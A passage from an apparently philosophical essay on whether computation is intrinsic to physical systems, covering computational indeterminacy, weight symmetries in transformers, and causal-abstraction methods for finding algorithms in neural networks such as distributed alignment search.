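The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini developed the main alternative, the *mechanistic account* of computation. Ma and Kanai describe it as the view that a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain states according to a rule. The rule refers only to differences between the states, so the system could use voltages, cogs or anything else with enough distinguishable states. Two physical states count as the same digit if the mechanism responds to them in the same way. For example, if 2.0 and 2.1 volts have the same effect on every later part of the circuit, they count as the same digit, and if 0.3 volts has a different effect, it counts as a different one. The circuit therefore determines which voltages are grouped together, even though the names "0" and "1" are arbitrary.

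On this account, Lerchner gets the explanation of the rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts backwards. The mapmaker can ignore the change because the circuit's later stages respond the same way to both voltages. If a designer assigned 0.3 and 2.1 volts the same symbol, the gate would still respond to them differently, and her description would no longer predict its output.

Lerchner answers that this hides the mapmaker but still requires one. He says a mechanism may have stable states, but someone still has to group them into a particular finite alphabet: "The mechanism provides the ink. The mapmaker must provide the alphabet." Yet a gate that settles into two stable ranges of voltage already has a finite set of states, so an alphabet seems to add only names for them.

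Bishop and Nasuto take the objection further in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They accept, as a test of descriptions, the rule of philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver that a good computational model must correspond to the parts and causal relations of the mechanism. But they hold that a system can fit a computational description very well without having any computational property of its own. They also argue that a computation which many different machines could run must be an abstract type, and that a mapmaker has to decide which machines belong to it. This last argument proves too much, because it would apply equally to weight. Many different objects weigh two kilograms, and nobody has to sort them first.

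Their argument about use is stronger. A chess program could control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, with the piece on each square setting the colour of one lamp. Whether the program is then playing chess or decorating a room depends on what people are doing with it, but it goes through the same steps to select its output either way. The example shows that what the steps are *about* may depend on human practice, but it doesn't show that human practice affects which steps occur.

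### Labels, variables and grain

Ma and Kanai think that arguments like Lerchner's run together three choices.

| Choice | Example | What a different choice would change |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Whether to call a high voltage 1 or 0 | Only the names |
| Boundary, variables and interventions | Whether to describe a group of brain cells by how often they fire or by the voltages across their membranes | Which causes and effects one can predict and test |
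| Grain | Whether to count several states as one | How well each state predicts the next |

They accept everything Searle and Lerchner say about labels. They propose counting a property as intrinsic only if it survives every renaming that leaves the system's dynamics unchanged, just as a triangle keeps its angles when we rotate the graph's axes. By this test, neither "computes AND" nor "computes OR" is intrinsic to the gate, but the pattern both descriptions share is. In that pattern, one of the two output states occurs only if both inputs are in the corresponding state.

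Ma and Kanai admit that a theorist, not the system itself, has to choose the system's boundaries, variables and interventions. They point out that every science requires such choices. They claim that once these choices are made, the system's own dynamics can determine the grain. One measure they mention is Erik Hoel's *effective information*, which is roughly how much we learn about a system's next state by setting its present one.

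Suppose a device has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves at random to one of those three, and from state 4 it always returns to state 4. If an experimenter sets the device to each state equally often, her setting gives her on average about 0.81 bits of information about the next state. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If she instead counts 1, 2 and 3 as a single state and sets the two resulting states equally often, her setting gives her exactly 1 bit, because each state always leads to itself. The measure is therefore higher for the coarser description, whatever she names the states.

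This result depends on the interventions available to her. If she cannot put the device into state 4, both figures fall to zero and the measure no longer favours either grain. Ma and Kanai accept this dependence, saying that the grain is independent of observers *given* a well-tested choice of variables and interventions.

### Can a choice of variables be wrong?

Ma and Kanai's reply depends entirely on the difference between choosing labels and choosing variables. They claim that experiments can't show a label to be wrong about a system, but can show that a choice of interventions or grain is wrong, because that choice predicts effects that the interventions may fail to produce.

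Suppose a thermostat turns a boiler on below 20 degrees. If someone describing it consistently calls cold "hot" and hot "cold", no experiment can refute his description. If he says instead that the day of the week controls the boiler, he can change the calendar and see that nothing happens. This refutes his theory but not his choice of variables, since he could have included the day of the week and given it no effect. But some choices of variables are bad in a way that no theory using them can repair. Suppose he divides temperatures into bands, one of which runs from 15 to 25 degrees. Within that band, the boiler will sometimes be on and sometimes off, and he won't be able to explain why. Ma and Kanai count this as a second kind of error, in which a choice of variables obscures a stable relation that a rival choice captures. Renaming the bands wouldn't fix this error, because one band would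 still include temperatures on both sides of the thermostat's 20-degree threshold.

Some labels seem open to refutation, but only because they include a hypothesis about what the labeled state does. Calling an internal state "the carry" implies that it affects the next digit, so researchers who use that label are mistaken if the state has no such effect. If they used a name that implied nothing about what the state does, the name couldn't be wrong.

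Ma and Kanai also argue on Lerchner's behalf that fixing a set of interventions is fixing an alphabet of permitted disturbances. This fits his remark about readouts and hidden states, and it is partly true, because someone has to choose the band before anyone can set the temperature to "between 15 and 25". But the experimenter does not choose what the boiler does next. Labels do not change predictions, so if choosing interventions were only a kind of labelling, the man with the wide band would have predicted the boiler as well as anyone else.

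*From Maps to Metabolism* gives a different reason to doubt that a mechanism can settle which computation is being performed. Marcin Miłkowski, another defender of the mechanistic account, appeals to evolution to say which computation a biological mechanism performs. Bishop and Nasuto reply that a mechanism with a single evolved function still supports incompatible computational descriptions, depending on how we divide up its states, and they cite the AND/OR gate as proof. But both descriptions of the gate divide its states into the same two groups, high and low voltages, and differ only in how they label them, so the gate does not show that we are as free to redraw the groups as we are to relabel them.

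### What each side still has to show

Lerchner and his allies need a better example, a system in which two different *groupings* of the states both predict every effect of every intervention but imply that the system carries out different computations. They also have to explain why choosing variables makes a computation depend on the person who chooses them, when choosing variables to describe a melting ice cube doesn't make the melting depend on that person. Lerchner treats voltages and stable states as real without a mapmaker, although physicists had to choose those concepts too.

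Ma and Kanai have shown at most that some choices of variables fail, so several may still pass. They rightly observe that we can describe a heart as a pump, a hormone-producing organ or an electrical oscillator without making it a creation of its observers. But those three descriptions are compatible, whereas two accounts of how a machine adds may contradict each other. They offer no principle within the system for selecting its variables, and they admit that different measures of grain can pick out different grains.

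Ma and Kanai ask what could make a system conscious, so they suggest that the choice of measure should depend on one's theory of consciousness. Someone who only wants to know how a machine calculates has no such theory to guide the choice. Ma and Kanai also concede that some readers may not want to call the structure that survives relabelling "computation". Preston could be one of them, since he holds that a gate computes nothing if nobody has ever matched its states with digits, even if it switches reliably.

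## Which facts about a running language model depend on an interpreter?

Philosophers call the problem with the AND/OR gate *computational indeterminacy*, meaning that the physical facts about a device do not determine which function it computes. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, start from a device's *grounding function*, which lists the physical output for each combination of physical inputs. Experiments can show this list to be wrong, so nobody can choose it freely. An interpreter then assigns symbols to the physical quantities. If two assignments give different functions in the same symbols, it is indeterminate which function the device computes.

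| When the output voltage is high | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs are high | AND | OR |
| Exactly one input is high | XOR (1 if the inputs differ) | XNOR (1 if the inputs match) |
| The only input is low | NOT | NOT |

NOT stays the same because it reverses its input under either labelling. Such functions are rare. By Fresco and colleagues' formula, they make up 4 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, and those four only copy or reverse one input. With five inputs, only 1 function in 65,536 stays the same. So we can't expect indeterminacy to disappear as circuits get larger.

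Column addition is one of the exceptions. A circuit that adds one column of a binary sum takes two digits and a carry, and produces a digit and a new carry. Swapping every 0 and 1 in its table gives the same table. The circuit therefore adds under both labellings, although a different voltage represents a carry of 1 in each.

Indeterminacy also affects devices whose states vary continuously. Fresco and colleagues imagine a box whose output voltage is the sum of its two input voltages. The box adds if we read the voltages as ordinary numbers but multiplies if we read them as logarithms, because the logarithms of two numbers add up to the logarithm of their product. The last step of a language model also allows both descriptions, without conflict. Adding 1 to a token's score multiplies its probability by about 2.7, before the software rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

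In all these cases the rival descriptions group the voltages in the same way. Lerchner's argument requires descriptions that group them differently, and Shagrir gives some in *Content, Computation and Externalism*. In a simplified version of his example, a gate distinguishes low, medium and high voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If low counts as 0 and medium and high count as 1, the gate computes OR. If low and medium count as 0 and high counts as 1, it computes AND. Under either grouping, the 0s and 1s assigned to the inputs perfectly predict the one assigned to the output.

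*On two different kinds of computational indeterminacy* separates this choice of how to group physical states from the choice of how to interpret the groups. But even Shagrir's groupings do not contradict each other, since both follow from a single table with three values. Shagrir replies that this fuller table is irrelevant, because when two people use two devices to add, we count the devices as equivalent for that task, even if only one has a third range.

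### Use, structure or a user

Shagrir concludes that a device's task determines which of its structures is the computational one, and that the task depends on what the device's states represent. He imagines a part of the human visual system that works out depth and a physically identical part of a remote creature's auditory system, and he thinks a good theory could attribute different computations to them. Sprevak argues more generally, in *Computation, individuation, and the received view on representation (2010)*, that computation must involve representational content, though the content may be of any type.

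However, content need not come from an interpreter. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, the philosopher Frances Egan discusses Shagrir's example of a device that we would call an OR gate if it moves an arm when either of two sensors is active, and an AND gate if it moves the arm only when both are. Similarly, the three-range gate would work as an OR gate if it drove a motor that responds to medium and high voltages, and as an AND gate if the motor responded only to high voltages. The motor responds as it does whether or not anyone interprets the gate. The later layers of a language model play a similar role, because they respond to some differences in their input and not others.

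Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, accepts that the voltages do not determine whether a gate is AND or OR, but thinks the gate still has one computational structure, which a table of its voltages describes completely. On his view, AND and OR are two uses of that structure. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would then compute different functions, as would two electrical gates that work at different voltages. Dewhurst admits that his view, taken to the extreme, might make no two devices equivalent. The same language model would then perform different computations on two makes of chip. Andre Curtis-Trudel avoids this by making computational identity relative to a labelling scheme, so that each system has only one computational identity once someone fixes the scheme.

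Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013) argue in *When does a physical system compute?* that a physical system computes only when a user employs it to predict the result of an abstract process. To add 01 and 10, the user encodes the digits as voltages, lets the hardware run, and decodes the final voltages as 11. Without encoding and decoding, the hardware only undergoes physical changes. The user does not have to be human or conscious, and whether there is one is an objective fact. For example, anyone watching a student with a calculator can check whether the student is entering and reading numbers.

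In a chat service, software encodes the user's text as token numbers and decodes the model's output as text, so on this account the model computes even when nobody is watching. The account is less clear about a carry inside the model. If a later layer can count as decoding what an earlier layer encoded, the carry needs no outside interpreter. Otherwise, the account covers the model's answers but not the steps it takes to reach them.

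### From voltages to text

A language model combines parts that engineers specified with steps that nobody specified, so what an interpreter contributes varies with the level of description.

| Level | What engineers' conventions fix | What the causal organisation fixes | What readers supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltages | The ranges in which the chip should operate | Which voltages switch a transistor | Units and names |
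| Bits | Which range is 1 | Which voltages have the same effects | Nothing, if they follow the convention |
| Floating-point numbers | Which bits give a number's sign, scale and digits | How the arithmetic circuits respond to each pattern of bits | Nothing, if they follow the convention |
| Matrix operations | The sizes and order of the operations | Which numbers affect which others | A choice of which operations to treat as one step |
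| Learned features | Almost nothing | Which inputs produce a pattern, and what the pattern changes | A choice of which patterns to treat as units, and names such as "carry" |
| Algorithm | Nothing | The effects that a correct description has to predict | A choice of variables and steps |
| Text | Which token each number stands for | Which numbers the model makes probable | The meanings of the words |

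Computers store fractions and very large or small quantities as floating-point numbers, which depend on a convention beyond the choice of which voltages count as 1. One pattern of 32 bits stands for 1 as a floating-point number and for 1,065,353,216 as an integer. But the hardware's behavior can fit one reading better than the other. When a floating-point multiplier receives this pattern and an ordinary number, it returns the ordinary number unchanged, as multiplication by 1 should.

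At these lower levels, a specification lets engineers distinguish a correct operation from a fault. If a chip multiplied 2 by 3 and returned 5.9, they could say it had malfunctioned. Nobody has written a specification for the model's method of addition. If the model answers 94 to 36 + 59, the answer is wrong, but there is no specification to determine whether the model carried out its method badly or correctly followed a bad method.

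Training does not fill this gap either. Basic training for next-token prediction scores only what the model predicts, so a model that adds by carrying digits and one that has memorized every sum get the same score if they make the same predictions. Even if training can give a model purposes, as some philosophers say evolution does for organs, the scores might show only that the model's purpose is to predict text, not that any state inside it has the purpose of carrying.

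Whether the model's text is correct again depends partly on designers' conventions. If someone swapped "95" and "85" in the list that the software uses to print tokens, the model would go through exactly the same activations, but the software would print the wrong sum. The swap would not change whether an internal state affects the output.

Readers also have to recognise the output as arithmetic. Leupold, in *What is the Role of the Observer in a Computation?*, imagines someone writing XY + Z = ZX, with a letter for each digit. This could be 29 + 3 = 32 or 59 + 6 = 65 in base ten, or 27 + 3 = 32 or 57 + 6 = 65 in base eight. Leupold notes that further sums would reveal the base. With familiar digits, one sum can be enough, since 36 + 59 = 95 is true only in base ten.

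### Changes that make no difference to the output

Some features of a model's internal description are as arbitrary as the choice to have a high voltage represent 1. Engineers could change them throughout the model, and it would still give the same probabilities for the same text.

The integers that stand for tokens are the simplest case. Suppose engineers swap the numbers for "cat" and "95", along with the two vectors that the model looks up for those numbers and the two sets of weights that produce their scores. Every activation before the final scores stays the same, and the two scores only change places. Claims about how the model processes "95" remain true after the swap, but claims about its token number do not.

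The second case concerns the *hidden units* in each layer's feed-forward block, which processes each position's vector separately. A simple version takes a vector *x* and computes *W*<sub>out</sub> σ(*W*<sub>in</sub> *x*). The weights *W*<sub>in</sub> produce one number for each hidden unit, σ transforms each number separately, and *W*<sub>out</sub> combines the results. *Privacy from Symmetry (2026)* uses the fact that reordering the units before σ is equivalent to reordering them afterwards. If engineers shuffle the rows of *W*<sub>in</sub> and the columns of *W*<sub>out</sub> in the same way, the output is unchanged. After the shuffle, "some hidden unit is active when there is a carry" is still true, but "hidden unit 512 is active when there is a carry" may have become false.

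The third change affects the vector that all the layers read from and add to, which researchers call the *residual stream*. Engineers can rotate it, multiplying it by an orthogonal matrix *Q*, which preserves lengths and angles. (Such a matrix may also reflect the vector.) They then have to make two compensating changes in the weights:

1. The weights that read the vector become *W*<sub>in</sub>*Q*<sup>T</sup>, where *Q*<sup>T</sup> undoes the rotation. Since *W*<sub>in</sub>*Q*<sup>T</sup>*Qx* = *W*<sub>in</sub>*x*, the hidden units receive the same numbers as before.
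2. The weights that write to the vector become *QW*<sub>out</sub>. The block's output is then the old output, rotated, so adding it to *Qx* gives the old sum, rotated.

As *ARO (2026)* explains, the token vectors, all the layers and the final scoring weights have to share the same rotation.

Whether this works exactly depends on how the model rescales the vector before each block. Many models use RMSNorm, which in its basic form divides a vector by a measure of its length. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length (a quarter turn takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and both have length 5), so rotating and rescaling give the same result in either order. If RMSNorm also rescales individual coordinates, engineers must first move that rescaling into the neighbouring weights, according to *QuaRot (2024)*. Transformations that change lengths, such as stretching the space in one direction, do not work this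 way.

Another method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the vector's numbers. It turns (3, 4) into (−1, 1), and a quarter turn then gives (−1, −1). Rotating first gives (−1, 1) instead. *KroQuant (2026)* tested both methods by applying a random rotation to vectors of 64 numbers. The largest discrepancy was 0.0000017 for RMSNorm, which is rounding error, and 0.92 for LayerNorm. But *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models (2026)* and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers (2025)* describe how to convert a LayerNorm model to RMSNorm form by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights. Engineers can then rotate the result.

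The following table shows which claims about an RMSNorm model remain true.

| Claim | Renumber the tokens | Reorder the hidden units | Rotate the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 5,021 is "95" | May fail | Survives | Survives |
| Hidden unit 512 is active when there is a carry | Survives | May fail | Survives |
| Some hidden unit is active when there is a carry | Survives | Survives | Survives |
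| The 17th number in the residual stream is high when there is a carry | Survives | Survives | May fail |
| Moving the residual stream in some direction changes the tens digit | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Two such directions are at right angles | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Rotating a model's coordinates can change what the chip physically does. *QuaRot* rotates models so that chips can store their numbers in only four bits. The chip rounds each coordinate separately, and a rotation can make rounding more accurate by spreading out a few unusually large values. The choice of coordinates therefore affects the rounded numbers, though it would make no difference if the arithmetic were exact. Whether "the 17th number" matters depends on how detailed the description is, but how the chip rounds doesn't depend on an interpreter.

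### Ma and Kanai's verdict on chatbots

The claims that survive all three changes also pass the relabelling test that Ma and Kanai propose for intrinsic properties. But Ma and Kanai have another requirement, that a system's variables constrain each other and sustain an organisation over time. In a standard chatbot built on a transformer (the kind of layered network described here), the activations are temporary, and anything that lasts is in the stored text, an external memory or the fixed weights. Because the chatbot starts afresh with every session, they conclude that it fails this requirement from one session to the next, however complex its processing of each token may be.

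This verdict concerns the kind of organisation that might matter for consciousness, at a particular timescale. The model could still have an intrinsic method of addition. A carry only has to affect the answer to the current sum, so it would be just as real if the activations disappeared a moment later.

### The algorithm that nobody specified

Claims about an algorithm can disagree even when they hold under every relabelling. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that takes four bits. In one description, the circuit checks whether the first two bits match and whether the last two match, then outputs 1 if the two results agree. In another, it computes the answer from all four bits in one step and copies it to the output, and it also records whether the first two bits match but never uses the record. Every state in one description corresponds to exactly one state in the other.

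The two descriptions differ on whether the comparison of the first two bits contributes to the answer. In the first description, changing the result of that comparison while holding the other comparison fixed changes the output, but in the second, changing the record while holding the single-step answer fixed does not change the output. Both predictions are correct because they concern different interventions. Changing only the first comparison in the first description requires changing both the record and the single-step answer in the second.

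This example comes closer to supporting Lerchner's argument than the AND/OR gate does. Both descriptions predict the effects of their own interventions, but they give different steps leading to the answer. The steps depend on which variables the interpreter chooses, though, not on how the interpreter labels them. A separate wire for each comparison would also be a reason to prefer the first description. A carry in the residual stream may have no wire of its own. A researcher can change the vector along a direction associated with carrying, but has to decide which of the vector's other features to hold fixed.

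Researchers can also do part of the computing themselves when they interpret a system. Leupold describes a process that repeatedly replaces letters in a string according to four fixed rules, while an observer reads each intermediate string and rejects unwanted runs. With one observer, the combined system recognises strings of *a*'s followed by an equal number of *b*'s, and with another, the same rules recognise strings of *a*'s whose length is prime. The observers are simple devices that could not recognise either kind of string alone. If a method of interpreting a network can contribute this much to the computation, using it to find an algorithm does not show that the network was running that algorithm.

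## Can any neural network be said to run any algorithm?

To find an algorithm in a language model, researchers have to translate thousands of activations into a few variables, such as the carry in an addition. They also have to tell whether the translation has found those variables in the model or computed them itself. Many rely on *causal abstraction*, a relation in which interventions on an algorithm and the matching interventions on a network have matching effects.

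Geiger and colleagues propose a version of this relation as a definition of implementation. They treat the network and the algorithm as causal models and require that

τ(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>)

Here *L* is the low-level model (the network), *H* is the high-level model (the algorithm), *i* is an intervention on the network, and ω(*i*) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. "Run" gives the values of all the variables under the intervention, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. A researcher can either intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The equation requires both routes to give the same result for every permitted intervention. Setting the inputs counts as an intervention, so the requirement covers ordinary runs too.

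### Three gates in a small network

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The answer is yes for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, and also for a diamond and a square followed by a smile and a frown. It is no for two diamonds followed by a smile and a frown. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons have not managed it.

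An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. If the inputs are 0s and 1s, three XNOR gates are enough, because an XNOR gate outputs 1 only if its inputs match. Gate B<sub>1</sub> compares inputs A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub>, gate B<sub>2</sub> compares A<sub>3</sub> and A<sub>4</sub>, and gate C compares the outputs of B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub>.

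A small neural network with four inputs, two layers of four hidden units and one output can do the same task. Each unit applies a function called *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

1. The units in the first hidden layer compute ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>), ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>), ReLU(*x*<sub>3</sub> − *x*<sub>4</sub>) and ReLU(*x*<sub>4</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub>). If *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> match, the units that compare them are both 0, and otherwise one of them is positive. Let *p* be the sum of these two units, which is the size of the difference between *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and let *q* be the same sum for *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub>.
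2. The units in the second hidden layer compute ReLU(*p* − *q*), ReLU(*q* − *p*), *p* and *q*.
3. The output unit adds ReLU(*p* − *q*) and ReLU(*q* − *p*), subtracts 0.99 times *p* and 0.99 times *q*, and applies ReLU. An output of 0 means yes, and a positive output means no.

| First pair | Second pair | *p* | *q* | Before the last ReLU | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
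| match | differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| differ | differ | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

At least one version of the paper prints the last two weights as 0.99, without the minus sign. That must be a mistake, because the output for two mismatched pairs would then be 1.98, which would wrongly count as a no.

To show that this network implements the three gates, we pair B<sub>1</sub> with the two hidden units that compare *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, and count B<sub>1</sub> as 1 if those units have equal values. We do the same for B<sub>2</sub> with the other two units in that layer. Suppose the input is 1, 1, 0, 0, so both pairs match and the answer is yes. We then set the units for B<sub>1</sub> to the values they take on the input 1, 0, 0, 0, which are 1 and 0. The output becomes 0.01, so the answer changes to no. Setting B<sub>1</sub>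 to 0 in the circuit of gates also changes its answer to no.

Geiger and colleagues call this kind of match a *constructive abstraction*. Each variable in the algorithm has its own group of variables in the network, much as Chalmers required each part of a computation to have its own physical region.

### A comparison that never takes place

The definition becomes more permissive if we may also recode the network's variables before grouping them. Geiger and colleagues show this with the circuit that works out the whole answer in one step and keeps an unused record of whether the first two inputs match. Call this the shortcut circuit, its record D<sub>1</sub> and its answer D<sub>2</sub>. No part of the circuit records whether A<sub>3</sub> and A<sub>4</sub> match, but we can work it out from D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub>, which are equal exactly when A<sub>3</sub> and A<sub>4</sub> match.

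| First pair | Second pair | D<sub>1</sub> | D<sub>2</sub> | XNOR of D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| match | differ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| differ | match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| differ | differ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

We can therefore translate D<sub>1</sub> as B<sub>1</sub>, and the last column as B<sub>2</sub>, without losing any information.

The interventions are stranger. To set B<sub>1</sub> to 0 without disturbing B<sub>2</sub>, a researcher has to fix D<sub>1</sub> at 0 and change the rule for D<sub>2</sub> so that D<sub>2</sub> is 1 if A<sub>3</sub> and A<sub>4</sub> differ and 0 if they match. On the input 1, 1, 0, 0, the answer then changes from yes to no, as it should. But to get this result she had to rewire the circuit, adding a separate comparison of A<sub>3</sub> and A<sub>4</sub> that the original circuit never made.

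On Geiger and colleagues' definition, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the system. If every reversible translation is permitted, the shortcut circuit implements the three gates. Many people would deny that it does, so they need a reason to exclude this translation.

### How researchers search for an algorithm

Researchers need some translation because trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Suppose one unit holds *c* + *x* and another holds *c* − *x*, where *c* is a carry and *x* is another number the network uses. If *c* is 1 and *x* is 3, the units hold 4 and −2. On a different sum, *c* is 0 and *x* is 5, so they hold 5 and −5. If researchers copy only the 5 from the second sum into the first, the units hold 5 and −2, which would mean a carry of 1.5.

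But the researcher can recode the units as their sum and their difference, which are 2 and 6 in the first addition problem. The units sum to 0 when there is no carry, so she replaces the 2 with 0 and then undoes the recoding. The units now hold 3 and −3. This makes *c* 0 and leaves *x* at 3, so she has changed only the carry. Apart from scale and sign, this recoding rotates the axes by 45 degrees.

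An *alignment map* is a function that recodes a layer's activations so that researchers can match them with an algorithm's variables. It has to be reversible, because they need to turn the edited variables back into activations. *Distributed alignment search*, a method that Geiger developed with other colleagues, learns the map automatically. A search for a carry would go like this:

1. The researchers decide which of the recoded variables will stand for the carry.
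2. They choose a base question, such as 36 + 59, and a source question, such as 20 + 31, which has no carry.
3. They run the model on both questions up to a certain layer and apply the map. They copy the carry variables from the source run into the base run, reverse the map and let the model finish.
4. According to the carrying algorithm, the answer should now be 85. A training procedure adjusts the map, but not the model, to make 85 more likely, and does the same for many other pairs of questions.

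They then test the map on new pairs. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the proportion of these pairs for which the model's answer after the swap is the same as the algorithm's answer after the matching swap.

Geiger and his collaborators could not find groups of units that corresponded to B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> in a network trained on the matched-pairs task, but they found both comparisons after rotating the activations of a hidden layer.

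### Every algorithm for the task

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what follows if it can be any reversible function. They proved that a network which solves a task then implements every algorithm for that task, on five assumptions:

1. One could list all the possible inputs in some order, as one can with finite texts.
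2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
3. At every layer, there are some activations that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a unit to itself, in a layer that suits the order of the steps, and every layer has at least one unit left over.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly meets the second, if its activations have unlimited precision. They admit that the third can fail in theory, but cite evidence that language models can produce nearly any token in practice.

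A model that has memorized every two-digit sum illustrates how the proof works. Each question produces different activations, so a map can assign each question a serial number and copy that number in full into every recoded variable. Any of these variables can then stand for the carry, because the question determines whether there is one.

When researchers copy that variable from 20 + 31 into 36 + 59, it carries the serial number of 20 + 31, while the other variables have the serial number of 36 + 59. This combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so nothing yet determines which activations it should become when the researchers reverse the map. The person building the map can therefore choose activations that make the model print 85, the answer the carrying algorithm would give. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Small enough changes to them don't change the answer,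 so there are infinitely many to choose from. Each combination can then have its own activations, which keeps the map reversible. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

She could do the same for any other addition algorithm. For each swap, she works out what the algorithm would do, and the model only prints the answer she has selected. The theorem covers only swaps that use values some input or earlier swap would produce, but researchers normally test only those.

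The proof also requires activations to have unlimited digits. A chip can store only finitely many values, so the theorem does not strictly apply to a physical machine. This limit is unlikely to matter much in practice, because a layer with thousands of activations has far more possible settings than anyone could test.

### Comparison with Putnam

Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than those of Putnam and Searle. Putnam's mapping of the rock held for only a single run, whereas Sutter and colleagues' maps give the right result for every input and every permitted swap. But the theorem does not apply to rocks, because they do not solve the task. The theorem is closer to Putnam's weaker claim about systems that already have the right inputs and outputs.

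Chalmers blocked that claim by requiring separate physical regions, because a system that kept a complete record in every region would soon outgrow the universe. In the new proof, every recoded variable contains a complete record. The record needs no extra space because a number with unlimited digits can encode any amount of information, and the variables don't have to be in separate regions.

The theorem also gives Lerchner the kind of example his argument needed. Two maps can group a network's states differently and each predict the effects of all its own interventions, yet imply that the network uses different methods. But the maps exist whether or not anyone looks for them, so it doesn't follow that the network computes only relative to an interpreter. The problem is that too many maps exist. If any map is allowed, "it carried the 1" is true of every model that adds correctly and meets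 the theorem's other assumptions, including one that has memorized the sums.

### Finding algorithms in untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tried to train some maps, because a map can exist without anyone being able to find it. They compared rotations with more flexible maps, which were reversible neural networks of up to ten layers.

They began with the matched-pairs task, using a network with three layers of 16 units that got more than 99% of the answers right. With rotations, they could find the two comparisons in the earlier layers, but accuracy fell sharply in the third. With flexible maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. A researcher who used only rotations might therefore conclude that the comparisons were no longer in an accessible form by the third layer, but one who used flexible maps would see no sign of this. Flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy, compared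 with about 50% for guessing, on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights, on a task called *indirect object identification*. For example, a model should continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm with untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them after training, although less accurately than before.

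These networks violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so this result does not follow from the theorem. It probably occurs because interchange-intervention accuracy counts only runs in which researchers have made a swap. An untrained model still has different activations for different sentences, and the map, rather than the model, can learn the task by turning these into activations that produce the right name.

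Maps needed less flexibility over the course of training. The largest Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was almost perfect from before the first step onward, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. So we may learn something about a model from how simple a working map can be, even if we learn nothing from the mere existence of one.

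Sutter and colleagues could not find every map that the theorem guarantees. They also tested an odd algorithm for the matched-pairs task, which copies the first object into a variable, then does everything else in one step. No type of map did much better than 50% on it. A flexible map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but when they trained it on 1.28 million, it did not exceed 55% even on the training examples. All 1.28 million inputs they checked had distinct activations, so the activations contained the necessary information, and the map probably lacked the capacity to use it. In the language models, the maps also failed on names that were not in the maps' training data.

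### Are linear maps safer?

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, which include rotations. One reason Geiger and colleagues mention is that later parts of a system can easily read information in linear form. Researchers have also used linear methods to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, grammar and the truth of statements. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which a variable that affects the output has a non-linear form.

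Some smaller networks provide counterexamples. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat lists of symbols. The networks encoded a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. A linear map cannot separate the two positions of a repeated symbol, because the vectors for both lie along the same line. Sutter and colleagues also cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix. This evidence is weaker, because a linear map can still isolate the few dimensions that contain the circle or helix, even though no single direction is enough.

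If researchers use linear maps because they assume that models store information linearly, they can't also treat what the maps find as independent evidence for that assumption. Sutter and colleagues admit that their results incline them towards linear maps, but they can't say exactly why the results support using such maps. Even linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of a task.

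*Parasite Features*, a later paper by Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), describes a more serious problem. Its example is a hypothetical language model with an added unit that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. The same layer has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

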